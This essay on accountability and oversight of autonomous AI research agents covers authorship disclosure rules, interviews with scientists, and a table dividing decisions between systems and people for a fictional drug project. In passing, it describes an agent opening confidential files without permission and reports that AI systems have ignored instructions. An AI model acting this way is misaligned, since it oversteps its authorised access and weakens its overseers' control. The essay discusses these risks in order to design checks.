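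A person can be named as responsible for a system's work without being able to find its mistakes. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes three connected problems: whether people can see what an agent did, who is responsible for it, and whether others can verify the results. If a system makes thousands of decisions and leaves no usable record of them, its user may be responsible in name for work that nobody could have checked. Scientists who intend to publish their results should therefore use only systems that keep a usable record.

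### What the rules require

Resnik and colleagues report that most publishers and journals now prohibit naming AI systems as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, maintains that these systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has over 4,500 member journals and said in 2023 that journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they had used AI.

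*AI and authorship*, which is more recent and more detailed, tells authors to disclose the tool, its version and provider, when they used it and for which tasks. This disclosure normally belongs in the methods section, and it covers agents that analyse data as well as chatbots that help with writing. The human authors alone are accountable, and they must verify the citations, data, code, statistics and conclusions, which is demanding for the output of a long Kosmos run.

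The law may also hold scientists to account. US federal regulations allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues have argued that doing research with AI without reviewing the output is reckless. They acknowledge that a charge based on an agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish carelessness from recklessness. A scientist who read the final report but not the code could plausibly be judged either careless or reckless.

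There is less guidance on the risks of the research itself. Tang and colleagues noted in 2025 that EU-wide rules on AI had begun to take effect, but that there was still no comprehensive way to define and analyse risk in scientific settings. An author can therefore follow detailed rules on disclosing an agent's work and still have little official guidance on which laboratory tools the agent should be allowed to operate.

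### What scientists want to keep

Researchers themselves have asked for more than correct answers. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. It identifies five dimensions of trust:

- **Validation:** researchers can check the results and the methods.
- **Privacy:** the system protects sensitive information.
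- **Objectivity:** researchers can recognise bias, such as a search that returns only studies in favour of a hypothesis.
- **Accountability:** someone has the job of verifying the findings and standing behind them.
- **Transparency:** researchers can see how the system reached an answer.

An agent could satisfy some of these and fail others. It might produce a correct, well-documented analysis after opening confidential files without permission. Ai2 therefore proposes testing agents' conduct as well as their accuracy, for example by checking whether a coding agent stays within its authorised files. Ai2 has yet to develop these tests with scientists.

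The scientists interviewed did not agree on where to limit the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist refused to use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some scientists welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but were uneasy about using it to review other people's unpublished work. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems can discuss might obstruct research on political violence, while others wanted stronger protection for sensitive data. The study was exploratory and drew on people Ai2 knew from earlier surveys, so it shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

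Several of the concerns were about the scientists' own skills. An early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach one day. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from it. EconoTimes reports that Ai2 thinks the effect of automation depends on the person and the task. Automating a familiar procedure may simply save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee may need to do it themselves to learn.

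This makes it hard to draw up one list of tasks that every laboratory should automate. A laboratory also has a reason to automate too much, because it saves time now, while much of the harm may fall on other laboratories that later hire people who never learned to analyse data. An inexpensive remedy would be for trainees to do some analyses by hand before comparing their work with the system's. This would preserve the skill and provide an independent check.

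Some evidence suggests that scientists already pay more attention where expertise matters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. The study doesn't show whether anyone gained or lost skills.

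A more distant worry is that nobody will be able to understand the results. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* compares systems that might produce such results to oracles, whose answers people accept without being able to verify them. By contrast, a specialist could explain the known mistakes of DiscoveryAgent and Kosmos once somebody had found them, although finding them was hard.

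### Does science need autonomous systems?

Hosseini (2026), a co-author of the review on authorship, goes further in the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, concluding that it doesn't. He considers three arguments in favour. The first is that faster discovery improves health. He replies that it does so only if the research serves human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into rules for a machine. The second is that autonomous systems save money, but he thinks such claims often leave out the costs of development, environmental damage, human oversight and redoing faulty work. The third is that they would help with urgent problems such as climate change. He answers that we already know enough to act on the climate, and that these systems produce a lot of poor or irrelevant output for people to sort through.

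Hosseini prefers AI that checks and strengthens research done by people. He objects to the phrase "humans in the loop" because it implies that people are an addition to a process that should be theirs. He also doubts that regulation or built-in safeguards would solve the problem, since AI systems have ignored instructions and people have found ways to bypass safeguards.

But slower discovery also harms people. If a new treatment would help 12,000 patients a year, each month of avoidable delay leaves 1,000 patients without it. These patients are harder to identify than accident victims, but the harm to them is just as real. Hosseini's point about the climate doesn't apply to a disease that has no treatment, because lack of knowledge is part of that problem.

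However, faster analysis shortens only the part of a project spent on analysis (Amdahl's law). If a project needs six months of analysis and then five years of laboratory and clinical tests, making the analysis ten times faster saves 5.4 of the 66 months, or about 8%. A one-week pause to check the plan adds less than half a percent to the total time.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, find signs that the delays are moving to later stages. They surveyed more than 600 scientists, who by their own estimates saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI. The scientists spent most of that time on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking results. Most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. But a backlog gives scientists less reason to want a system that produces more hypotheses, so Google's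 commercial interest is less likely to explain that finding.

That finding supports Hosseini's preference for tools that check research, but not his rejection of autonomy, because checking a long run may itself take an autonomous audit agent. The delay is a good argument against making people approve every search or calculation, but a much weaker one against a short pause before a system recruits volunteers or starts a new experiment.

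### Dividing the decisions

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that AI continuously compare hypotheses with new results and record the hypothesis behind each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Scientists would thus keep control of slow, expensive commitments and delegate frequent work that can be reversed.

The table below illustrates how the arguments above apply to a project on velorin, the fictional liver drug. It is not an official standard. "System alone" means that the system acts within technical limits and leaves a record of what it did. "System, then review" means that the system acts, but a person checks the work before anyone outside the project relies on it. "Person first" means that the system waits for a person's approval before acting.

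| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which published papers on liver inflammation to search for and read | System alone | The search is cheap to repeat, provided that the search terms reveal nothing confidential |
| How to repair code that has crashed | System alone | A sandbox contains the damage, and a saved state can undo it |
| Which mice to compare, and with which statistical test | System, then review | The team can repeat the analysis, but the authors must be able to defend the choice; a trainee should try it by hand first |
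| Which hypothesis to test next on existing data | System, then review | A poor choice wastes hours of computing and harms nobody; a scientist may still want to choose, for the sake of understanding the project |
| When to repeat a routine measurement that the laboratory has already approved | System, then review | The risks are well understood, and the equipment can enforce safe limits |
| Whether to send patients' records to an outside service | Person first | Nobody can reliably recall the records once they have left |
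| Whether to order materials and begin a new type of laboratory experiment | Person first | The system has no safety record for this work; dangerous research also needs expert approval before any planning begins |
| Whether to recruit volunteers for a study of velorin | Person first | An ethics committee must approve the study, and a check before launch can prevent harm that a later one can't undo |
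| Whether to submit the paper, and with what claims | Person first | The authors will have to answer for it |
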